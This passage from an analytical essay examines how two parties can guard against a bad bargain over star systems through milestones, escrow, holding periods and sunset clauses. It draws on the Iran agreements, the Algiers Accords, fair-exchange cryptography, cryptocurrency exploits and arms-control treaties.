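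Trump declared the memorandum over on July 8. American forces bombed Iran on 13 consecutive nights, July 11 to 23, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). The 60 days ran out on August 17 without an extension. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that the planned peace talks never took place, and Iran's foreign ministry said the same. Trump had repeatedly said talks were under way.

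In late September, negotiators in New York explored another phased deal, in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). By December 1, the talks had been deadlocked for months, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Three days later, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full, as CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports. Trump was saying he no longer needed a deal.

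The memorandum's failure is poor evidence against milestones in general, because it had barely any for its opening steps. Better milestones might not have saved it, since each government seemed to think it could outlast the other. Staging did postpone the concessions that would have been hardest to undo. Iran had not diluted its enriched uranium under the memorandum, and the United States had not ended its sanctions, so each could return to its earlier position without having lost much bargaining power.

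### Performance and wisdom

Accurate inspections in Iran, like the clean reports on B, could not show whether the terms were worth accepting. American critics of the 2015 deal objected to its expiry dates and to its acceptance of limited enrichment. Gulf governments objected that it did nothing about missiles or Iran's allies in the region. Supporters had a good reply, which the Carnegie Endowment commentary takes from the arms control scholar Steven Miller: no state had ever willingly accepted so many constraints or so much transparency under the nonproliferation regime. Inspectors could not have settled any of these arguments by finding the right number of centrifuges, because all of them were about the terms.

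Khamenei later claimed that Iran's negotiators had ignored his red lines on verifiable sanctions relief, and that he had wanted a shorter term than ten years. If so, the delegates accepted terms that their principal had told them to refuse. His claim is hard to weigh, because he allowed the deal to go ahead and had good reason to distance himself from it once it had failed. But even if he was right, the IAEA's visits would not have revealed the problem, because they checked Iran's compliance rather than the sanctions relief that Iran needed to verify.

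Similarly, Boxerman reports that analysts thought the 2026 memorandum favored Iran and suggested that Trump was trying to wind down an unpopular war. Perfect Iranian compliance would not have shown that they were wrong.

### What a milestone for wisdom would measure

A could add a milestone that tests the bargain itself, which would be met if A, using the information available when it signed, would still accept the exchange for the next ten systems. Neither A's delegate nor B should judge whether this milestone is met.

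Part of the test would check the value of what A is giving up. A new survey team could value the next ten systems from A's own archive without seeing the delegate's figures. If its estimate was three times as high as the delegate's, somebody would have to explain why before the transfer went ahead.

The remaining milestones would concern what A gets from the agreement. Inspectors would measure the suffering B causes across all its industries, not only through the practice named in the agreement, so that a switch to an equally cruel variant would count against the deal. They would also compare B with similar communities that had made no deal. Suppose A gives B ten systems a year, valuing each system at 1 unit and a full year's abstention at 15. B stops completely, but the practice has also fallen by 80 percent in the comparable communities. If B would have followed the same trend, the agreement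 accounts for only a fifth of the improvement, so A is giving up 10 units a year for a benefit worth 3.

That comparison would show that the terms were flawed only if A could have known about the decline when it signed, for example from its own trade records. This condition matters to B because if A could fail the milestone just by changing its mind, B would have no assurance of receiving the remaining systems.

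Finally, A could give the original evidence to a panel of its own members who had no part in the negotiation, and ask them whether they would sign. To test the panel, A could mix in invented agreements, some deliberately flawed and some sound. If the panel caught three in ten flawed agreements and rejected one in 20 sound ones, A would have rough estimates of both error rates. Real flaws may be harder to spot than invented ones, especially if a counterparty has hidden them.

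A review of the terms can take place before B has done anything, unlike a check on B's performance. If each review has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, reviewing the terms before every tranche, including the first, gives an expected exposure of 23 percent, compared with 32 percent if the reviews start after the first tranche. But with a 5 percent false alarm rate, a sound agreement would pass all ten reviews only 60 percent of the time.

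Asking a second panel to confirm each rejection would help much less here than it did with the power readings. If both panels had to find the flaw independently, the chance of catching it at each review would drop from 30 percent to 9 percent, and expected exposure would rise to 62 percent. A would do better to let one rejection pause the transfer while others investigated the reasons. A mistaken rejection would then delay the deal without ending it, though B might want payment for abstaining while it waited.

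## Escrow and holding periods

While reviewers investigate a doubtful tranche of systems, somebody has to hold it. If A holds it, B must trust A to hand it over after B has abstained. If B already has it, the review comes too late to prevent the transfer. Escrow avoids both problems by giving the tranche to a third party.

### How an escrow works

Suppose A and B appoint a custodian for a tranche of ten systems. They first write down what B must do, who will check it and by what date, to reduce later disputes. A then transfers title to the custodian, so A can no longer sell the systems or withhold them after B has performed. B begins its year of abstention only when the custodian confirms that it has the title, so B does not risk a year's profit on A's word. If the inspectors report that B abstained, the custodian passes the title to B. If B failed, or the deadline passes without a report,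 the title returns to A, so A loses nothing if B breaches the agreement.

These steps protect both sides against defection. They do not help A if ten systems were too much to give for a year's abstention, because B would still earn the tranche.

A certificate of title would not stop B from launching a probe early, so the custodian would also have to control B's launch sites or some component that a probe cannot fly without.

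Three other arrangements resemble escrow, but work differently.

| Arrangement | Who holds what | If a party breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party holds the asset that is changing hands | The asset returns to its owner |
| Deposit | The other side or a third party holds money from the party making the promise | That party loses the money |
| Hostage | The other side holds something the promising party values, even if nobody else does | The holder can keep or destroy it |
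| Guarantee | A third party promises to pay, and usually holds nothing | The guarantor pays, if it can |

All of these arrangements can give B a reason to abstain, but only escrow prevents B from getting the systems until it has abstained.

Buyers of private companies often leave part of the price with an escrow agent for a year or more after the sale, and can claim on it if the seller's statements about the company prove untrue. This comes closer to protecting against flawed terms, since a false statement may have led the buyer to pay too much. But if every statement was true and the buyer misjudged the company's value, the seller gets all the money.

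### The Algiers Accords

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets, worth $12 billion according to Fortune (2016). By January 1981 the two governments had agreed to exchange the money for Iran's 52 American hostages, but neither wanted to go first, because the other might then keep both.

Algeria mediated between the United States and Iran, and its *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), dated January 19, set out commitments that both governments had formally accepted. The Bank of England would hold the frozen Iranian assets in an account belonging to Algeria's central bank, which acted as escrow agent. The Algerian government would decide when Iran had met the condition for releasing the assets. According to Time, Iran was likely to trust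 the Bank of England because the bank had loudly protested against the freeze.

The exchange had four steps:

1. The United States transferred $7.955 billion in cash, securities and gold to the account.
2. Algeria's central bank confirmed that the assets had arrived, which obliged Iran to free the hostages immediately.
3. The Algerian government certified that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank told the Bank of England to release the assets.

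Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the assets would go back to the United States. If the United States withdrew but Algeria certified the hostages' departure within the 72 hours, the payment would still go ahead. Without this rule, Washington could have waited until the hostages were about to leave and then cancelled the payment.

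The United States also had to prevent anyone else from seizing the assets during the transfer. Carter (1981), in *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages*, told Congress that he had cancelled other parties' rights over them, including those from court orders. He also directed banks to reverse any entries that had used Iranian deposits abroad to cover Iranian debts.

The hostages left Iran on January 20. Only about a third of the released assets went straight to Iran.

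| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repaying loans from groups of banks that included an American one | $3.667 billion |
| Kept in escrow for other bank debts and disputed amounts | $1.418 billion |
| Paid to Iran | about $2.87 billion |

The first of these sums turned out to be too large. In April 1981 the governor of Iran's central bank, Ali Reza Nobari, said that Iran had owed at least $400 million less, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US bankers cheated Iran, Central Bank official says*. Money was left over after the loans were repaid. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), an arbitration body that the accords set up, found that this was partly because Iran had already paid some of the foreign lenders directly. Iran's records should have shown those payments, so its negotiators may have been partly responsible for the mistake.

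The accords did not say what should happen to a surplus. The Tribunal relied on a general American commitment to restore Iran's financial position as far as possible, and ordered the United States to return most of the money. Iran's news agency reported the return of $454 million in May 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Escrow had not prevented the error, since the assets left the account as the accords required. Iran recovered the surplus because it was money, because a tribunal had authority over the dispute, and because the United States obeyed. If A discovered after six years that it had given B too many star systems, the first condition would not hold.

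### The account Iran stopped refilling

The accords also ended lawsuits against Iran in American courts and sent the claims to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. To assure claimants that Iran would pay, the two governments created a second fund, described in the Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into a security account and sent the rest to Iran. Iran had to refill the account whenever awards to claimants reduced the balance below $500 million, until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it.

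Iran refilled the account for many years. But on November 5, 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to $253.6 million, and Iran did not restore the minimum. Iran later argued that only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest, and that the account therefore already held more than enough. The United States replied that Iran had agreed to a fixed minimum, knowing that the number of claims would fall. In 1996 the two governments agreed to pay part of a settlement due to Iran into the account, but the balance remained below the minimum.

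The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal sided with the United States in 2000 but did not order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply once the obligation was clear. Iran did not comply, and *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) formally requested that it do so, while acknowledging that the Tribunal had no power to enforce its decisions. The Tribunal also refused an American request to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran paid.

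The account still gave the claimants most of what they needed. The State Department, quoted by The Jewish Press (2016), said the Tribunal had resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims, with payments of more than $2.5 billion. Although Iran could not take back what it had deposited, nobody could make it deposit more. If A wants security from B, A should therefore ask for the full amount at the start and reduce it as B performs, rather than accept a smaller sum that B promises to top up.

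### Why two parties need a third

Cryptographers have studied whether two parties who distrust each other could make an exchange without an intermediary like Algeria. They call an exchange fair if either both sides get what they were promised or neither gets anything.

In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed that no fixed sequence of messages allows two people to exchange signatures on a contract fairly. Neither person has the other's signature at the start, and both do at the end. Each message gives something only to its recipient, so at some point one person must have a valid signature while the other does not. The person who has it can then stop sending messages, much as a party to a staged exchange can withhold its last instalment.

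Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner extended the result in 1999 to digital items in general. They related it to a known problem in computing, which is that a computer cannot determine whether its partner has quit or is merely slow if messages can take any length of time to arrive. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange is impossible unless everyone can trust some identified participant from the start.

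Adding random choices can make an exchange nearly fair. Suppose A and B each secretly choose heads or tails and then swap their choices, with A winning if they match. If they could swap fairly, neither could influence the result. But Cleve showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that in any two-party procedure of this kind, one side can bias the other's result by quitting at the right moment. With r rounds of messages, the possible bias is at least proportional to 1/r, so more rounds can reduce it but not eliminate it.

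Gradual release allows a small advantage of this kind. Suppose A and B exchange secret digital keys one bit at a time. If B stops after receiving a bit from A, B is only one bit ahead, so A has twice as many possible keys to try. This matters little if their computers are equally fast.

Stopping early matters much more when the parties have unequal computing power. Suppose B can test a trillion keys a second and A only a billion. If B stops with 50 bits of A's key still unknown, it can try every remaining possibility in about 19 minutes. A, with 51 bits to find, might need 26 days. Gradual release has given both parties nearly the same amount of information, but B can still recover the key it wants long before A does.

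### Calling the third party only in a dispute

*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) describes two ways to use a trusted third party. Both sides can send everything through the third party, an approach the paper describes as foolproof but extremely costly. Or they can use an optimistic protocol, in which they deal with each other directly and contact the third party only if something goes wrong.

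*Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) describes an optimistic protocol that Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed for exchanging digital signatures. Alice first sends Bob her signature, encrypted so that only a third party can open it, along with a description of what she wants in return. Bob can't read the signature, but he can check that it is genuine. He then sends his own signature, and Alice replies with hers in readable form.

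If Bob never answers, Alice can ask the third party to abort the exchange, and it will then refuse to decrypt her signature for him. If Alice receives Bob's signature but doesn't send hers, Bob can take his signature and her encrypted one to the third party. It checks that his matches Alice's description, decrypts hers and gives it to him. Most exchanges should never need the third party, because neither side gains by cheating.

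Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange* that a third party that joins only after a dispute has begun must be able to produce the missing item, revoke the item already delivered, or provide compensation of equal value. They rank compensation as a weaker form of fairness, because the injured party does not get what it bargained for.

These requirements are hard to meet in A and B's bargain. A third party could revoke B's title to a system before a probe launches, but could not recover the system after B has settled it. If B breaks its promise to abstain for a year, the third party cannot restore the lost abstention. It can only compensate A, and only if B has deposited something valuable enough. A should therefore have the custodian hold each tranche from the beginning.

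Pagnia and colleagues add that neither party should be able to revoke an item on its own, because that party could wait until the exchange was complete and then take the item back. A could do the same if it were allowed to reclaim a tranche whenever it announced that the terms were flawed. An independent panel would have to decide whether they were.

The custodian must also know what to accept. Pagnia and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a text on some subject and asks the custodian to accept anything that contains certain keywords. A seller who knows the test can put the keywords in a worthless text and still be paid. They note that this would not be formally unfair, because the text passed the buyer's own test. A ban on B's practice by name would leave the same kind of loophole.

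### When a delay helps

A holding period is a fixed delay between a decision and the moment it takes irreversible effect. It can be combined with escrow or used without a custodian.

In the 1990s Stansfield Turner, a retired admiral and former director of the CIA, proposed a scheme he called strategic escrow. The United States would take perhaps a thousand nuclear warheads off their missiles and store them some distance away, in the hope that Russia would do the same. Russian observers would count the warheads and watch the storage site. A country preparing to use its stored warheads would need time to put them back, and its rival would know. The observers could not stop the Americans from removing a warhead, so this was not escrow in the usual sense. B could similarly store its probes and their fuel at separate sites, with observers from A at both, so that A would have some warning of an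 unauthorised launch.

A delay before money can be withdrawn sometimes gives people time to reverse a theft. The DAO was an investment fund run by computer code on Ethereum, a public digital ledger. On June 17, 2016, a thief exploited a flaw in the code and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million, into a new account. Under the fund's rules, the thief could not withdraw the money for several weeks. Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about what to do. On July 20, most of them adopted a software change that moved the money to an account from which investors could withdraw it.

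A minority refused to adopt the change and continued with the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. They argued that the code was the agreement and that the thief had only done what it allowed. The dispute resembles one over flawed terms, because the code worked as written and the investors had not understood what they had accepted. The investors needed both the delay and a community willing and able to override the agreement.

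Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose members voted on changes to its code. Its emergency procedure required a proposal to wait at least a day before it could take effect. On April 16, 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer the project's funds to the attacker. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, and approved the proposal. The project lost about $182 million. Anyone could have examined the proposal during the delay, but no one reviewed it effectively.

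The DAO's investors could see at once that their money was in the wrong account, and knew they had a few weeks to act. Beanstalk's members had lost nothing during their delay, so somebody would have had to read the proposal and recognise the danger. Flawed terms are more like the Beanstalk case, because everything can look fine while B is keeping its promises.

A holding period therefore works only if somebody reviews the decision, recognises the flaw and can stop the transfer in time. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the review takes place, a 30 percent chance that the reviewers then recognise the flaw, and an 80 percent chance that they can then stop the transfer in time. The holding period then has about a 22 percent chance of stopping a flawed tranche. With a holding period before each of ten tranches, A's expected exposure would be 33 percent, compared with 23 percent if the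 review always took place and the reviewers could always stop the transfer.

A can improve these chances by changing what happens when nobody acts. Under the usual rule, a tranche goes ahead at the end of the delay unless somebody objects. A could instead require signed approval from the independent panel, so a missed review would stop the transfer. B would then need some protection against endless delay, such as a payment for each month the panel is late.

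### Holding the 100 systems

Escrow lets A postpone the irreversible step while assuring B that the systems are set aside for it. The table compares three schedules, each with a yearly review. The last column shows what each schedule is worth to B if the terms are good and B values a system received a year later nine-tenths as much.

| Schedule | Expected exposure if each review has a 30% chance of finding a flaw | If each has a 5% chance | Value to B, in systems received today |
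|---|---|---|---|
| Ten systems a year, starting at once | 32% | 80% | 65 |
| The same, but each tranche held for two years | 16% | 72% | 53 |
| All 100 held and released together after nine years | 4% | 63% | 39 |

Holding everything until the end protects A very well if the reviews are good. But B would need about 168 systems after nine years to be as well off as under the first schedule, and A has only 100. If a review then found that A's delegate had made a mistake, and the custodian returned the systems to A, an honest B would have abstained for nine years and received nothing. A could deposit money to pay B for those years, though this would add to the cost of the deal.

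The longer delay also helps much less if the reviewers share a blind spot. If there is a 50 percent chance that none of them can see the flaw, no holding period would bring A's expected exposure below 50 percent.

Putting more systems in custody also creates a risk that someone will capture the custodian. Forethought similarly says that controlling a body strong enough to enforce an agreement between great powers would become "the highest-stakes game in town." Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems might reduce the problem, since in principle their designers could make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. Nobody has shown that this can be done for systems with so much at stake.

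A 1 percent chance each year that someone captures the custodian and takes whatever it holds adds up to an 8.6 percent chance over nine years. If all 100 systems are in custody, A could lose them all. If A deposits only the next ten at a time, it risks only ten, but B has no assurance about the rest.

Dividing control can also help. If three custodians independently face the same risk, and a release requires any two to agree, the chance that someone captures two of them within nine years is about 2 percent. That estimate depends on the custodians being independent, and three AI custodians built on the same model might all fall for the same trick. The Algiers arrangement separated custody from the decision to release, but Algeria controlled both the certificate and the instructions to the bank.

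Escrow cannot hold wealth that does not yet exist. Forethought discusses this problem for agreements about resources that people expect to own in the future. If a government later auctions star systems, the parties can put present-day money in escrow, and the winner can use it to bid. But if the government gives every citizen a free share, those shares may be worth far more than everything people own today. The parties would then have to promise part of a future windfall, and common-law courts generally do not enforce the transfer of income expected from a contract that does not yet exist.

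A already has a recognised claim, so it can deposit its title, but B is offering future behavior, which it cannot deposit. B could deposit some of its present wealth as security, but if that wealth is worth only two star systems, A can recover at most that much when B breaks its promise. If B keeps its promise but the promise was never worth 100 systems, A has no claim on the deposit.

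## Sunset and review clauses

An end date can free A from a bad bargain, since A can decline to renew without proving a breach or a mistake. The date limits how long flawed terms can bind A, but it does not recover what A has already given away.

A sunset clause ends an obligation on a set date unless the parties renew it, while a review clause only gives them a chance to re-examine it. If they disagree when the date arrives, the obligation ends under a sunset clause but continues under a review clause.

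### What happens at the deadline

| Default | If nobody acts | If only one side wants to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The obligation ends | It ends |
| Continuation unless a party objects | The obligation continues | It ends, if the other side objects in time |
| Continuation | The obligation continues | It continues |

International law presumes that a state cannot withdraw from a treaty with no clause on ending it or leaving it, as the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains in *(Re)discovering the continent*. Parties who want a way out therefore have to write one into the treaty.

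Lapse and automatic renewal give A the same legal power to leave. As with a holding period, the choice matters if A's officials miss the date, because automatic renewal can keep A in a bad agreement and lapse can end a good one. Lapse is safer against flaws nobody has noticed, because someone other than the original delegate can be required to make a new case for continuing.

A review clause that leaves the agreement in force entitles A to a meeting but does not let A withdraw. If the terms are flawed in B's favor, B can attend the review and refuse to change anything.

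### Ending the wrong promise

Suppose A transfers ten systems a year for ten years, and B promises to abstain from the practice permanently. A values each system at 1 unit and each year of abstention at 2. After 50 years, the abstention has been worth as much to A as the 100 systems it transferred, and A gains from then on.

Suppose A's delegate, as a precaution, adds a clause under which the whole agreement expires after 20 years. By then B has 100 systems, and B's abstention has been worth 40 units to A. B can resume the practice and keep the systems, much as a boundary can outlast the treaty that created it. The clause has turned a good bargain into a loss of 60 units for A. B might agree to renew, but it could ask for another payment, and A has no systems left to offer.

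Choosing an earlier date does not solve the problem. A would lose 80 units if the agreement ended after ten years. If it ended after five, A would have given up 50 systems for abstention worth 10. The five-year clause would help A only if the terms were bad enough. For example, if the abstention were worthless, the clause would cut A's loss from 100 units to 50.

Critics of the Iran nuclear deal had a similar worry about its expiry dates, because when the limits on Iran ended, it would not have to return the money it had earned.

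B would be unlikely to accept a sunset clause that ended A's duty to transfer systems but left B's own promise in force, because A could then secure permanent abstention for only ten systems. The parties could instead agree that each tranche of ten systems commits B to permanent abstention in a tenth of its industries. If the agreement lapsed after three tranches, B would keep 30 systems and three-tenths of its industries would stay free of the practice.

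### Lending the systems

A more complete fix is for A to give B only the right to use the systems, while A or a custodian keeps title. That right ends on the same day as B's promise to abstain from the practice. If the parties do not renew, A gets its systems back and B can resume the practice.

A must still be able to evict B when the licence ends, and the licence should cover only things that B can use without exhausting them. A star like the Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so collecting its light for 20 years would use about four billionths of what it has left to give off. If B dismantled a planet, however, A could not get it back. A might allow light collectors but ban mining and fortifications, and require equipment that stops working unless A renews its access codes.

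B would offer less abstention for a licence than for ownership, and how much less depends on its patience. The first 20 years of use are worth 88 percent as much as permanent ownership if B's discount factor is 0.9, but only 18 percent as much if it is 0.99, so a patient B would offer far less for the licence.

B would also have little reason to maintain its equipment near the end of the term. A could promise to buy whatever B had built, but if the price was high, A might have to renew a bad agreement because it could not afford the purchase.

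### How long treaties last

Governments often set end dates for agreements even when they expect to go on cooperating. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a limited term as insurance against later events, beyond the states' control, that change what each of them gains. Her theory predicts that states will use limited terms more when they face more uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome.

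A small example shows how these factors interact. Two states share 10 units a year, starting with 5 each. A later shock will leave one with 9 and the other with 1, but neither knows which. If each state's utility is the square root of its share, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 4 units, so each would give up as much as 1 unit a year to ensure a return to an even split. If the shock would only move the shares to 6 and 4, each would give up at most about 0.05 units a year. States indifferent to risk would give up nothing in either case.

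Koremenos tested her predictions on a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) uses a version of the sample with 234 agreements, made between 1925 and 2004, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half have a limited term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that the share is over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

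These shares are close to the shares of agreements made under serious uncertainty about future conditions. In a working paper with the same title as the book, Koremenos (2009) reports such uncertainty in 80 percent of economic agreements and 48 percent of environmental ones, based on an earlier sample of 145 agreements. One set of coders judged the uncertainty and another recorded each treaty's design, which reduced the risk that one judgment would influence the other. Her statistical tests also supported the prediction.

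The working paper's counting rule makes limited terms look more common than they are at any given time. It counts an extended treaty once but a renegotiated treaty as a new agreement. Over 20 years, two states that renegotiate every five years produce four agreements, and two states with a permanent treaty produce one. If half of all pairs of states followed each practice, 80 percent of the agreements counted would have a limited term, compared with half of those in force at any given time.

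The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries whose production was growing wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues that they could not have agreed on the quotas without an end date. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement.

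Because coffee grows back, a country with too small a quota in 1965 lost sales that year but could still sell its 1970 harvest under a better quota. By contrast, if A gives away too many star systems in the first agreement, it will not have them when it negotiates the second.

The uncertainty in Koremenos's theory is also about what happens after signing, so the theory describes bad luck more than flawed terms. A sunset clause covers both because it lets A leave without a reason. Because A might leave even a sound agreement, B will probably offer less for it.

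### Holding out for a better deal

A shorter term can also make an agreement easier to reach. In Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, two states have to choose between two deals before they can cooperate. Each prefers a different deal, and both lose something while they wait for the other to give in. The longer the deal will bind them, the more each gains by holding out for the one it prefers.

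Suppose a side gains 1 unit a year more from the better version of a deal than from the worse one, and loses 2 units for each year without a deal. Ignoring discounting, getting the better version of a 20-year deal would make up for 10 years of holding out, and getting the better version of a 200-year deal would make up for 100 years.

Patience also delays agreement. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is 20 percent better than the worse one and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree, with a 63 percent chance of agreeing within the first year. With a discount rate of 1 percent, his formula gives an average delay of ten years. Patience also makes a deal easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose, so agreement may take longest between the states most able to comply with it.

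*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this idea on a random sample of agreements. Agreements without a limited term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short. This fits Fearon's argument but doesn't prove that limited terms shortened the negotiations, because governments may choose permanent treaties for subjects that are harder to negotiate anyway.

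The theory also depends on how the parties bargain. If they can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement however patient they are. With private information, patience can either delay agreement or speed it up. Fearon's version for shorter periods assumes that the gains from cooperating disappear at a certain date, but a sunset clause doesn't quite do that. If A and B expect to renew a 20-year deal on the same terms forever, they have as much reason to fight over those terms as if the deal were permanent. A short term should speed up bargaining only if they expect to renegotiate the terms when it ends.

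Faster agreement could also give A's reviewers less time to find a flaw before the delegate signs. That risk may be acceptable if the term is short enough and the concessions can be reversed.

### Antarctica: a review that nobody requested

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica when twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. The treaty set aside the dispute over their claims and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. It had no end date, but after it had been in force for 30 years, any member with voting rights could call a conference to review it. If the conference approved a change that did not take effect within two years, any member could give notice to leave.

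Forethought says the signatories included the review partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. It suggests that this may have made the treaty possible.

The Antarctic Treaty's 30-year wait before members could call a review conference ended in 1991, and no government called one. Governments had already been negotiating over minerals for years. In 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France turned against it the next year. In October 1991 treaty members signed the Madrid Protocol, which took effect in 1998 and bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

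The mining ban continues by default, subject to a review clause, although people often say that it expires in 2048. From that year, any voting member will be able to request a review of the protocol. Changing the ban will then no longer require every voting member's agreement, but the threshold will still be high, and the ban will stay in place until binding rules on mining are in force.

The Antarctic Treaty governments could replace permission to mine with a ban because nobody had started mining. If the treaty had divided up the minerals in 1959 and companies had extracted them, a review after 30 years would have come too late.

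### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: from a term to permanence

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and all members promised to pursue disarmament negotiations. According to *The Continent of International Law*, states were still negotiating the treaty's duration six years after talks began. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty. Italy and West Germany were among the states reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever on terms whose effects they could not foresee.

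The compromise was an initial term of 25 years. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The clause did not list ending the treaty as an option. Every five years, members could also review how the treaty was working.

In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. As part of the package, they strengthened the five-yearly reviews, adopted principles for disarmament and called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. But states unhappy with the pace of disarmament could no longer threaten to block the next extension. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty stayed in force.

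Permanence makes sense if the main danger is that more countries will acquire nuclear weapons. It looks worse to a government that gave up the option of acquiring them because it expected the nuclear powers to disarm. That government can complain at every review, but the other members do not have to offer it anything. A would be in a similar position if it gave up a sunset clause in return for regular reviews before it was confident the terms were good.

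### New START: one extension, then expiry

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years.

In 2020 the Trump administration held out for better terms before extending New START. It sought limits on more of Russia's warheads and a role for China, but left office without a deal. President Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin then extended the treaty for the full five years, two days before it would have lapsed. The deadline had encouraged hard bargaining, but the parties could still extend the existing terms.

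They had no such option the next time. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries voluntarily observe them for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had made no formal agreement when New START expired on February 5, 2026.

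No new treaty replaced it at that point. Trump called for a better one, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. A political statement like this can preserve some restraint, but it includes no inspections and either government can abandon it at any time.

Both countries still had warheads in storage that they could put back on missiles, so neither had permanently given up its bargaining position. The expiry did harm mainly because it removed legal limits both governments had said they were willing to keep for a time. A clause allowing repeated extensions would have made it easier to keep those limits, while still letting either side refuse.

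### Twenty years at a time

Forethought suggests a version of this approach for great powers dividing future resources. Their first deal would cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and would commit them to negotiate over later resources near the end of that period. Forethought's reason is that governments may not know how their values or ways of making decisions will change, particularly if leaders do not fully trust or understand the advice they get from AI.

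Limiting what the deal covers can protect A more than limiting how long it lasts. Suppose A's 100 systems are spread evenly through a sphere around B with a radius of 50 light years. During the first deal's 20 years, even a probe travelling near the speed of light could reach only the six or so systems within 20 light years. If the deal covered only those systems, A would lose at most those six if the delegate accepted flawed terms. But the deal would also have to ban launches towards the other 94, since a probe launched in year 19 could arrive long after the deal expired.

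Forethought acknowledges two weaknesses in the proposal. The side that is stronger after 20 years can demand better terms, which would destroy much of the benefit of agreeing early. Both sides may foresee this and race to gain strength before the deadline, which could also break the first deal.

Forethought's model of two powers competing for 10,000 units gives an idea of how serious these problems are. Suppose they renegotiate over nearly everything after 20 years, and each gets the least it would accept instead of a contest, plus half the remaining surplus. The table also shows the case where they value every unit equally, so there is no surplus and their shares roughly match their odds of winning a contest.

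| Odds of winning a contest at renegotiation | Stronger side's share, logarithmic values | Stronger side's share, linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 51% | 60% |
| 80:20 | 58% | 80% |
| 90:10 | 70% | 90% |
| 99:1 | 96% | 99% |

If each side values resources logarithmically, a small lead gains it very little, so a race is tempting mainly when one side might become dominant. In that case, waiting to divide the resources can also lead to a large loss. If each side is equally likely to end up with a 99:1 advantage, renegotiating later is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 21 percent of the resources, compared with the 50 percent it could have secured at the start. With a 90:10 advantage, it is worth as much as a guaranteed 46 percent.

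If both sides have linear values, as groups with moral aims may nearly have, each still gets half the resources on average, so renegotiation doesn't lower the agreement's expected value to either side. But each percentage point a side adds to its odds of prevailing is worth another percentage point of the resources, so both sides have a reason to race from the beginning.

The parties could reduce both problems by keeping the old division in force until they agree on a new one. If somebody could enforce this, the stronger side would gain little from its lead. But if the old division came from flawed terms, A would be stuck with it, because B could refuse to change it. A might therefore ask for a guaranteed minimum, such as 20 percent of the later resources, and leave the rest open to renegotiation. The guarantee would protect A if A grew weaker, and a mistake in the first agreement would not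 determine how the parties divided the rest.

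## Renegotiating or annulling a deal made by mistake or fraud

Years before an agreement is due to end, A may discover that the terms are flawed. It can then try to renegotiate, which requires B's consent, or seek annulment, which requires a judge or another authority to find the agreement void because of how the delegates made it. Making either route easier helps A correct mistakes, but B can then rely less on A's promises.

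### The hold-up problem

No contract can cover everything that might happen. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked how far the parties can fill the gaps by including a procedure for revising the terms. They found severe limits, because the parties can always discard the original contract, including the procedure, and negotiate a new one.
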